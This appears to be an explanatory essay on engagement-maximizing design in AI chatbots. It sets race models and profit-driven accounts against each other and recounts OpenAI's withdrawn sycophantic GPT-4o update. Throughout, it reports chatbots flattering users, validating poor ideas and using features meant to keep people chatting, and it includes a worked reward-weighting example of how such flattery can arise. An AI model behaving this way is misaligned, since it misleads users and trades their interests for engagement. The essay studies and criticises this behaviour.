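# Engagement-Maximizing Design in AI Products and What It Shows About the AI Race

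## What is engagement-maximizing design in AI products?

Engagement-maximizing design means choosing a product's features or an AI model's behavior because they increase use or bring people back, whether or not those people benefit. Social media made the practice familiar, and companies that sell AI chatbots now have the same opportunity. In November 2026, Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

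Most talk of an "AI race" is about who will first build the most capable system, but the companies in that race also tune their products so that people use them more. This effort to keep users looks like a sideline or a source of funding if the companies mainly want to reach some capability first, and like the business itself if they mainly want profit and growth. Which goal comes first matters for safety, because a company afraid of losing a race has different reasons to be careful or to cut corners than one afraid of losing customers.

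### How companies measure use

Engagement means how much people use a product, measured in messages, minutes, session length or days of use. The number of daily active users is how many different people use it on a given day. Someone who sends one message and someone who talks for six hours each count once, so this number doesn't show how much each person uses the product. Weekly and monthly counts work the same way over longer periods. OpenAI publishes the weekly count, which Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* calls a curious choice, since most companies report monthly users.

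Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) defines "day X" retention as the fraction of users who use the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. If a hypothetical app gains 10,000 new users on June 1 and 3,000 of them open it on June 2, its day-1 retention is 30%. If 600 of them open it on July 1, its day-30 retention is 6%. A new version that raises day-30 retention "by 30%" in relative terms would increase the rate from 6% to 7.8%, so 780 people would come back instead of 600.

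An extra 180 people may not sound like much, but the gain repeats with every day's newcomers. If the app gains 10,000 new users every day, and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the retention rates for day 1, day 2, day 3 and onward, then

daily active users = 10,000 × (1 + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

A change that raises retention on every day after signup increases the number of daily users by much more than any single day's retention figure would suggest. A company can also increase its daily users by advertising to new people while retention falls, so investors and product managers tend to look at both measures.

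A team that wants to know its day-30 retention has to wait thirty days. Irvine and colleagues, most of whom worked at the chatbot company Chai Research, therefore also used mean conversation length as a quicker proxy. It is the average number of messages a user sends per session.

### Where the wish for engagement enters

A company can act on these numbers when it trains the model, when it chooses between versions, and when it designs the interface.

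A chatbot starts as a language model that predicts text. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called a reward signal, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company tries to reward, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the finished model behaves.

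Developers often build a reward signal from human feedback. People rank or rate answers, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those judgments, then use its predictions as the reward signal. The signal reflects whatever the raters prefer, including preferences they might not defend if asked.

Engagement gets in when use itself supplies the ratings. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so Irvine and colleagues took their labels from what users of the Chai app were doing anyway. If the user wrote back, the chatbot's reply counted as engaging. If the user left, the last reply counted as a failure. Another label marked replies that the user had asked the app to regenerate. The team trained a reward model on these labels, had the chatbot draft four replies each time, and showed the user the one with the highest score. (Strictly speaking,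 this steers a chatbot without retraining it. The team described it as a first step toward full reinforcement learning.)

These labels don't record whether a conversation benefited the user. That may be defensible for an app that sells chitchat, and Irvine and colleagues argue that entertainment is the whole point of such a bot. For a general assistant, the same labels would count against an answer so complete that the user had nothing left to ask.

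The choice between versions is a separate matter. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behavior. OpenAI runs small tests of this kind before it releases a model update, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Chai's longer trials followed groups of new users for thirty days. One of them compared three reward models with the same chatbot running without any:

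| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that produced the longest conversations had the lowest retention. So time spent and retention are different targets, and a company can truthfully deny pursuing one while it pursues the other.

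A/B tests also pick up any change in behavior, whatever its cause. When the Chai team added one second of delay to each reply, conversations got about 3% shorter. A company can see from a test which version people used more, but not why, and a more flattering answer can produce the same gain as a better one. Engagement can therefore shape a model that was never trained on usage data, if the company trains several candidates and keeps the one people use most.

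The interface is the part of engagement-maximizing design that users can see. Memory lets a chatbot refer to earlier conversations, notifications prompt people to reopen an app, and a persona gives the software a name and a manner. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which long-term memory made conversations feel more personal and supportive, and targeted follow-up questions increased both engagement and how much people disclosed. The same review notes that longer conversations are not necessarily better. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined six months of posts in a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that some users saw its closing offers ("Would you like me to...") as a way to keep them chatting.

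Researchers who study interfaces call a design that works against its user a "dark pattern" or "deceptive pattern". *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) applies the term to chatbots and cites limitless topics and support for many parallel chats as features that prolong sessions. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) proposes a narrower category, the "relationship-based deceptive pattern", for interfaces that exploit users' impulse to build and maintain relationships to get them to put the product's interests above their own. Both terms are hard to apply because the same memory feature can spare someone from explaining their allergy again or make them feel guilty about leaving.

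### Useful, deliberate and drifting

High use can come about in at least three ways, and people who argue about AI products often run them together.

People sometimes use a product a lot because it helps them, and OpenAI claims this is true of ChatGPT. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is reasonable, but people also return to slot machines. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and that relying on it is acceptable when the person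 would endorse that reliance on reflection. This is probably the better test, but it is much harder to apply to a billion people because usage logs don't record what someone would endorse on reflection.

In other cases a company sets out to hold attention. Chai is the clearest example, because its researchers published the objective, the method and the results. Such design is easiest to find in companion apps, which mainly offer a continuing relationship with an AI character such as a friend, a partner or a figure from fiction. Legal definitions are broader. California's *SB 243*, enacted in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots". The law firm ZwillGen reproduces the definition, which includes AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition depends on what a system can do, not how a company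 sells it, so a general assistant with a memory and a warm manner comes fairly close to meeting it.

Deliberately designing for engagement can be harmless, as when a novelist tries to keep readers turning pages. The concern is about particular methods. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) calls one group of them "emotionally manipulative engagement design".

Drift is the least intuitive of the three, because nobody has to want the result. A team might test forty small changes in a year and keep the ten that bring the most people back. Some of those ten might work because they improve the answers, and others because they make the model agree with people slightly more often. By the end of the year, the product would flatter people more, even though nobody chose that. OpenAI gave roughly this explanation for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, saying that the update's component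 changes "had looked beneficial individually".

The update made the model more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Anthropic describes it as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true and helpful. A model is sycophantic if it praises a bad business plan or abandons a correct answer because the user seemed unhappy with it, but not if it praises a plan that is actually good.

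Sycophancy and engagement-maximizing design overlap, but one can occur without the other. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) points to a commercial incentive for sycophancy, because companies gain from products that users enjoy and agreeableness is one way to make a chatbot enjoyable. However, Noshin and colleagues cite technical research that traces sycophancy to learning from human feedback in general. Raters who like agreement will teach a model to agree even if the company never looks at retention data.

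Anthropic's figures suggest that sycophancy is hard to eliminate. In 2026 the company examined 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude pushed back and kept its praise in proportion. It flagged 9% of conversations as sycophantic overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's written instructions tell Claude not to flatter people, so the company probably did not intend this behavior. A sycophantic answer therefore does not by itself prove that somebody was maximizing engagement.

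Written rules help more against deliberate design than against drift. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to pursue revenue or push upgrades. In its example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and the right answer is that the free plan may serve them well. OpenAI has also described this part of the document as a commitment to optimize answers for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Despite both promises, a product can still drift toward maximizing engagement if its developers habitually keep whichever versions people use more, even if neither they nor the model have that goal.

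Whether a company designed a product to maximize engagement or drifted into it affects how much the case can tell us about motives. Deliberate design is fairly direct evidence of what managers wanted. Drift is weaker evidence because it shows only what they measured, but it is still some evidence, since companies choose their own metrics.

### Two explanations of the race

One explanation of the AI race is that developers compete on capability. Each tries to build a powerful system first because it expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage or fears what a rival would do with the system. Safety work takes time, so each developer is tempted to do less of it than it would without competitors. Game theorists have modeled this race formally. Developers also reason this way about themselves. Askell and colleagues, for example, write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks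 it better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

The other explanation, the capital-accumulation account, is that AI companies behave as they do because competing firms have to earn money, expand and satisfy investors, and a more capable model is one means to that end. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), writes that as AI systems "move from novelty to habit", people use them more deeply and persistently, and that this predictability strengthens the economics and supports long-term investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed a goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that shortfalls in users and sales added to worry inside the company about paying for its AI infrastructure.

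Product design might help to tell these explanations apart because much of it, such as making a chatbot flatter its users or making it awkward to say goodbye, does not make AI systems more capable. If companies devote scarce staff and computing power to such features, a pure contest for capability does not seem to fully explain their behavior. However, the features could still serve that contest by bringing in money. Friar describes a loop in which better models bring more users, users bring revenue, and revenue buys the computing power for the next model. Askell and colleagues likewise call commercial success central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for frontier research.

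Both aims can appear in the same memo. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He told staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization and to delay other products, AP reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. According to Fortune (2025), he also promised a new reasoning model that beat Google's Gemini 3 in internal tests. A company's desire for more users therefore fits either explanation. Cases where keeping users conflicts with something else, such as a more capable model or the users' own good, are more informative because the company has to choose.

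## What do race models and capital-accumulation accounts predict about products?

Race models formalize the contest for capability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early one that is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A race with nothing to sell

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which falls at random between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

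c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore cost speed, one for one. If μ is large, ability mostly decides the race. If μ is small, a team can win by being careless.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

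In the simplest version, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.) Suppose all the teams have settled on the same s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning gets it s on average, where losing to a rival gets it s(1 − e), so a win is worth an extra se and the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Nobody wants to change course when the gain equals the cost:

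se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

This holds when μ is below en. Above that, cutting corners gains so little that every team chooses complete safety.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. Halving the enmity would raise s to 0.4 for five teams and make a race between two teams completely safe.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks. If every team knows every other team's capability too, the leader is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 67% in both cases, compared with 50% when no team knows any capabilities, even its own.

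Nobody in this model uses an AI before the race ends. The teams earn no income during the race and decide only how careful to be, so the question of whether a chatbot should flatter people can't arise.

### Customers outside the payoff

Customers do appear in a much more detailed model from November 2026. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides each lab's computing power, or compute, between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research to build up. Each lab tries to maximize

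e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

H is the total danger from all the labs' work, T is the lab's arrival date, and r is the rate at which the lab discounts the future. Π is a commercial prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is the lab's value without the prize.

Three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximize their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. The labs race because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and because a head start improves its odds of winning the prize at its rivals' expense. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers H by at least 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule.

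The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs chose to put half their compute into research. The model therefore shows how much slower the same labs would go under a common rule, not that real labs will take 18 months. Even that result depends on the assumed danger. With a full-speed risk of 25%, racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

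Customers receive whatever compute is left, but serving them adds nothing to a lab's payoff. Gan points out that a lab that could choose its own safety share would therefore move compute from customers to safety research. Gan avoids this by fixing the safety share at 5%. Under the common rule, the labs then devote almost 95% of their compute to customers for nearly six years. Gan acknowledges that the game has "no prices or demand" and that revenue from services could change both the speed of the race and who benefits.

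Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), examines whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their services without delaying any capability, while taking it from research slows the frontier. This choice affects how much service people get but does not determine what the service is like to use.

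The prize in Gan's race model is commercial, so such models can also describe people who want money. They differ from an ordinary account of business mainly in when the money arrives. A racing lab gets the money at the end of the race, while a company that sells subscriptions has to persuade customers to keep paying each month.

Evolutionary race models, in which developers copy whichever strategies earn the most, come a little closer to representing monthly income. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in which the fastest developer earns a small benefit each round and a very large prize at the end. When the end is near, the prize outweighs everything else, and developers who ignore safety take over unless disaster is very likely. Careful developers do better when the end is far off, because the small benefits then matter more. Steady income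 therefore makes the race safer in this model, but it goes to the fastest developer whether or not anyone likes the product.

There is also some evidence that people behave as race models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more but could end in a setback. Participants chose it more often after their opponent had, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The findings about opponents and race position need replication because they come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their original hypotheses had failed.

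### No prediction is not a contrary prediction

None of these models includes users who can leave, a price they might refuse to pay, or a retention rate, so the models don't predict whether an AI company will design its products to maximize engagement. If a company tuned its chatbot to bring people back, that wouldn't refute Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Product design can count for or against a race model only with an extra assumption, most naturally that a company in a race spends scarce staff and compute only on things that speed up its research or help pay for it. Engagement-maximizing design would then be hard to explain if it did neither. But product revenue can fund research, so this condition is hard to meet, and many cases that look like evidence against a race will turn out to be consistent with one.

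### Profit as the purpose

The capital-accumulation account starts from the business. Karl Marx wrote the movement of capital as M–C–M′. An owner advances money (M) to buy commodities (C), such as machines and labor, and sells the product for a larger sum (M′). The purpose is the increase, and since M′ can be reinvested as the next M, the process has no set end. AI companies spend the money on chips and researchers and earn it back through subscriptions, advertising and fees from other companies.

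Competition forces managers to do this even if they aren't greedy. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) imagines a company, Dotori, that sells an AI companion. Its rivals could undercut it by selling users' behavioral data to insurers, retailers or political campaigns, or they could give companions away and let advertising steer intimate conversations. Dotori would then have to do something similar or lose customers, even if its managers disliked the idea. This closely resembles the argument of Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team cuts safety because the others might. But here companies sacrifice their users' interests for revenue, and they don't have to be competing to reach a goal first.

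Investors also want growth, because those who buy shares at a price that assumes rapid growth can lose money even if the company stays profitable. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the quarterly pressure on public companies to show progress leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites a similar argument by Leggett, who describes corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose" and therefore as better than individual capitalists at obtaining a return.

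O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further and treat the race itself as a product of this system. They argue that growth in profits, data extraction and market dominance drives companies such as Google and OpenAI, which are in an arms race. If that is right, "race or profit?" is a slightly misleading question, because the profit motive could produce the race. They don't discuss engagement, though, or what their argument implies for how chatbots behave.

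### Who wrote about products

Writers who blame capitalism for the dangers of AI often say little about AI products. In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, Carrigan (2023) objects that the physicist Max Tegmark explained competition between AI companies by invoking "Moloch", a mythical name for a race that destroys everyone in it. Carrigan thought political economy was the obvious place to look for an explanation. The complaint is fair, but the post is short and doesn't discuss what the companies sell.

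The journalist Garrison Lovely makes the argument at greater length, first in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) and then in his book *Obsolete*. Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), describes its subject as the political economy of replacing human labor, which AI companies have been open about wanting to do. In this version, the money comes from employers who would rather pay for software than wages. That predicts heavy spending on coding tools and office agents, but doesn't obviously predict a chatbot that makes people reluctant to log off.

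One objection to this argument is that capitalism can't be necessary for a dangerous race, because the Soviet Union had no shareholders and still rushed to build nuclear and biological weapons, often with little regard for safety. The objection is much weaker against a capitalist explanation of engagement-maximizing design, since a government racing to build a weapon has no subscribers to keep. Looking at products can therefore help tell the explanations apart.

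The security technologist Bruce Schneier does discuss products in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026). He argues that developers choose to train models that please people with flattery and an air of competence, when they could constrain the models to act in users' interests. He lists sycophancy among the technological problems, which developers could work on but haven't made a priority. His "capitalism problems" include who benefits from AI and who pays for its energy. He accepts that capitalism steers technology, so his position is compatible with the capital-accumulation account, but it isn't an argument for it.

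Shoshana Zuboff's theory of "surveillance capitalism" directly addresses how companies make money from people's behavior. According to the summary in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (Olof-Ors and Smit, 2025), companies such as Google and Facebook collect the data that people leave behind and use it to predict their behavior. Advertisers then use those predictions to reach people when they are most likely to buy. Better predictions earn more money and need more data, so the companies want people to spend more time on their services. The companies also control the interface, so they can test what makes people click, and they can shape behavior as well as predict it.

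Zuboff's 2019 book predates ChatGPT, but Olof-Ors and Smit apply its theory to chatbots that seem human. They argue that people who treat a chatbot as a friend will give it more reliable data and be less keen to see it regulated. They call this outcome intentional, but they infer the intention largely from who profits, which is weaker evidence than an internal document would be.

The advertising theory is also a doubtful fit for companion apps, many of which earn their money from subscriptions. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) argues that the data mostly stay inside the company, where they improve the model that gets people to disclose more. It also argues that the company earns money from users' reliance on a relationship, because they pay to keep it going. The study included interviews with 20 long-term users recruited through Reddit communities.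 The interviews help explain how users experience a company's decisions, but they can't show why the company made them.

### What the profit motive predicts

These authors rarely state predictions that evidence could contradict, but several follow from what they argue.

One prediction is that companies will try to create lock-in, making it hard for users to leave even when a better product exists. A chatbot that has learned about someone for two years is hard to replace, and a companion whose memory requires a monthly payment is even harder. Memory is also useful to users, so offering it is only weak evidence that a company is seeking lock-in. It would be stronger evidence if the company made it hard for people to take their history elsewhere, or charged them to keep access to a relationship they already had.

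The capital-accumulation account should predict that companies design products to increase whatever they get paid for, which isn't always engagement. A company that carries advertising earns more when people stay longer. One that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing from the extra hour and has to pay for the computing power, so it should care more about whether people renew. Chai's trials suggest that longer use and renewal can call for different products.

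These accounts predict that companies will add features because they increase use, even when the features don't improve the product. Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, found something like this in ordinary software. They collected 90 examples of new AI features from 53 applications and concluded that companies placed them to maximize use, whether or not users benefited. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the list of conversations and didn't let people remove it. WhatsApp added access to Meta's assistant to the bar people use to search their own messages. The researchers suggest that wide adoption helps companies justify higher prices and look innovative. However, their sample is mostly software that they and their contacts use, and they don't claim the harm to users is deliberate. The examples also show companies pushing people to try a feature rather than getting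 them to keep using it.

Finally, the capital-accumulation account predicts that companies will sometimes trade safety for growth even when they gain no capability from it. This prediction separates the two explanations better than the others do. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team cuts safety because precautions slow it down. But suppose a company finds that its chatbot agrees with people too readily, and that a quick, cheap correction would make some of them use it less. Delaying the correction would bring the company closer to a more powerful AI only through the revenue it kept. If companies often delay corrections like this, speed alone is a poor explanation for why they compromise on safety.

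### Attention in ordinary economics

Standard economics leads to much the same conclusion without relying on Marx. The most useful model here comes from Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*. They developed it for services such as Facebook, but the mathematics isn't specific to social media.

Each platform chooses how addictive to be, which the model calls d. A user then decides which platforms to join and how much attention, a, to give each one. The user's benefit from a platform is u(a, d), and it has two important properties:

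- For any given amount of attention, a higher d lowers the benefit.
- A higher d raises the benefit of spending one more minute.

Platforms are free to use, and each earns money in proportion to the attention it gets. Giving attention is a burden to the user, who has only a limited amount, A. An addictive platform is worse to join and harder to stop using.

Competition affects addictiveness in two opposite ways. Someone with several platforms to choose from can easily quit a bad one, which pushes platforms to be less addictive. But each platform can also take time away from the others by being more addictive. Economists call this business stealing. Which effect is stronger depends on how scarce attention is.

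Ichihashi and Kim illustrate this with u = 1 − e^(−(a − d)) and a cost of 0.5 for each unit of attention. Their functions give these results:

| Attention available (A) | Addictiveness, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's net benefit, one platform | User's net benefit, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

When the user's available time is A = 0.6, they give all of it to a single harmless platform, because they would happily spend about 0.69. The platform therefore gains nothing by being addictive. A second platform can't increase the total, so the two compete for shares of it, and the user ends up worse off than with a monopoly. When A = 0.9, the user would prefer to stop at 0.69, but a monopolist makes itself addictive enough to get the rest. Two platforms can't make themselves as addictive, because the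 user could drop one and spend the time on the other, so competition leaves the user better off.

More competition makes platforms more addictive when people have little attention left to give. Having many platforms has a similar effect, because they share the same limited attention. The result also depends on people using several platforms at once. If each person could join only one, competition would drive addictiveness down to zero. If making a product addictive is expensive enough, competing platforms make their products more addictive than they would if they decided together, however much attention people have. In that case the companies would earn more if they all agreed to a limit, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. AI labs under Gan's common rule would have the same incentive to break it.

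Ichihashi and Kim note that this model also covers a service that asks for personal data at sign-up and uses it to personalize what it offers. People dislike handing over the data, but afterward they have more reason to stay. Chatbots fit the model fairly well in this respect, since their memory can work in much the same way.

The model also has a result that conflicts with the argument of Eom and colleagues. When platforms charge a fixed price and don't earn anything from attention, they choose zero addictiveness, because a better service lets them charge more. Eom and colleagues expect the opposite from companion apps, where people pay by subscription and the company profits from their reliance. The disagreement comes down to foresight. Ichihashi and Kim's user knows how addictive a platform is before joining and stays away if it is too bad. Someone who signs up to a companion app out of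 curiosity may have no idea how they will feel about it in six months, and by then canceling means losing the relationship. I­f people can't see the dependence coming, a subscription offers them much less protection. (Even in the model, a fixed price doesn't always leave people better off, since they have to pay it.)

Some economic models predict that competition can benefit users. When a feature makes a product both better and more absorbing, Ichihashi and Kim find that competition gives people more of it and improves quality. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user who compares how several AI providers have committed their models to behave and picks the one that will serve them best. In equilibrium, the user does about as well as they would with a single perfectly aligned model, even if no provider shares their goals exactly. This result assumes that people can judge in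 advance which model will do them the most good, but they may judge a flattering chatbot to be the better one, which is partly why such a chatbot is a problem.

Other economic models include users in the market for AI but do not settle what products it will produce. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) studies the makers of models, the platforms that offer them and the users who choose among platforms. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) compares advertising with subscriptions for an AI answer service. It finds that the most profitable policy differs from the one best for the company and users together only where the choice has little effect on revenue. This finding offers limited reassurance, because the model caps how much any answer can help or hurt the user. If the cap is low enough, revenue necessarily determines which policy is best for both together in most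 cases.

A product might also harm its users without bad incentives. Many people regret the time they spend on online platforms, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a more basic cause than company incentives may be that people's preferences are inconsistent. Someone may keep scrolling and wish they hadn't, so a company that honestly tries to learn what they want from their behavior will draw the wrong conclusion. If so, harm to users doesn't by itself show that a company put profit first. Stronger evidence would be that the company knew about the harm and kept the design because it increased use or revenue.

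### Predictions to test

The table lists what each explanation predicts. "No prediction" means that the finding wouldn't count for or against a race model without further assumptions. The capital-accumulation account has the opposite weakness, because its defenders can explain almost any decent act as a long-term investment in reputation. The clearest evidence against it would be a company that accepted a lasting loss of users for the users' own good, without pressure from a lawsuit, regulator or scandal.

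| Situation | Race models | Capital-accumulation account | Economics of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature raises use but adds no capability | No prediction | The company adds it if it pays | The company adds it if it earns money from attention |
| A safety fix is quick but would cost users | No prediction | The company delays or weakens it | The same, unless users can see the harm and leave |
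| A rival pulls ahead in capability | The company cuts safety to catch up | It protects customers and revenue first | No prediction |
| More competitors enter the market | Less safety, in most versions | More pressure to copy profitable practices | More addictive products if attention is scarce |
| A product moves from advertising to a flat fee | No prediction | Less interest in minutes, more in lock-in | Less addictive products, if users have foresight |
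| A developer has no shareholders | It still cuts corners if it is racing | Less engagement-maximizing design | The same design if it still sells attention |

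## Why did OpenAI release a sycophantic GPT-4o, and what followed?

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of ChatGPT that users liked but some staff distrusted. The company released it, withdrew it within days, and then spent more than a year adjusting how agreeable ChatGPT was. The episode is a fair test of the capital-accumulation account because OpenAI had to choose several times between keeping users coming back and another of its stated goals.

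OpenAI published two explanations soon after it withdrew the update. Employees, some speaking anonymously, later gave reporters a more detailed account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal, covered the company's change of strategy that winter. Low (2025) reposted the Journal story as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

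### Training on what users prefer

OpenAI once paid little attention to how often people used its products. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track use by the hour, day, week and month. The idea was controversial among researchers, who until then had cared about whether a demonstration impressed people. Turley recalled them asking why it would matter if anyone used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

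GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. People who helped train it told Schechner and colleagues that it was popular largely because it had learned from the public. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same question, and OpenAI trained the model on which one they preferred. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

Early versions of GPT-4o with a lot of this training did not do noticeably better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company put an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote, it did far better than the company expected. The training also increased ChatGPT's daily active users, a gain that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the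 model unsafe.

This is some of the best evidence in the case, because OpenAI apparently kept using a method that made ChatGPT more popular without making it much more capable. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and a test of scientific reasoning can miss real improvements that an ordinary user would notice at once, such as clearer writing.

OpenAI couldn't always tell what users were responding to. In August 2024, it released a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer in experiments. It said in its *Model Release Notes* that it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed but didn't yet have a good way to do so. This wasn't sinister, but it meant the model's behavior could drift in ways OpenAI couldn't fully describe.

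### What went into the update

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI wrote that each update involved a new round of training. Teams often test many small changes to the training separately, then combine the promising ones into a single model.

The April update included changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't explain what that signal measured.

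An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer points out the flaw, while a flattering answer praises the plan. The developer scores both answers from 0 to 10 on two signals:

- The primary signal, which stands for accuracy and usefulness, gives the candid answer 8 and the flattering answer 6.
- The approval signal, which predicts whether the user will press thumbs-up, gives the candid answer 5 and the flattering answer 8.

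If w is the weight on approval, the total reward is

(1 − w) × primary + w × approval

This comes to 8 − 3w for the candid answer and 6 + 2w for the flattering one. The two are equal when w = 0.4, and above that weight, training favors flattery.

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.25 | 6.50 | Candor |
| 0.35 | 6.95 | 6.70 | Candor |
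| 0.45 | 6.65 | 6.90 | Flattery |

Suppose the weight starts at 0.25 and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.1. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so each team can truthfully report that its change did no harm. Both changes together raise the weight to 0.45, which puts the flattering answer ahead.

In real training, a model produces many different answers, and each round makes the higher-scoring ones only slightly more likely. But a small advantage that persists over many rounds can change a chatbot's manner a lot. OpenAI published no weights, so nobody outside the company can say how far the balance moved in April.

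OpenAI had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

### The testers and the A/B test

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of ability and behavior and checks for safety problems. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check", before it runs a final A/B test.

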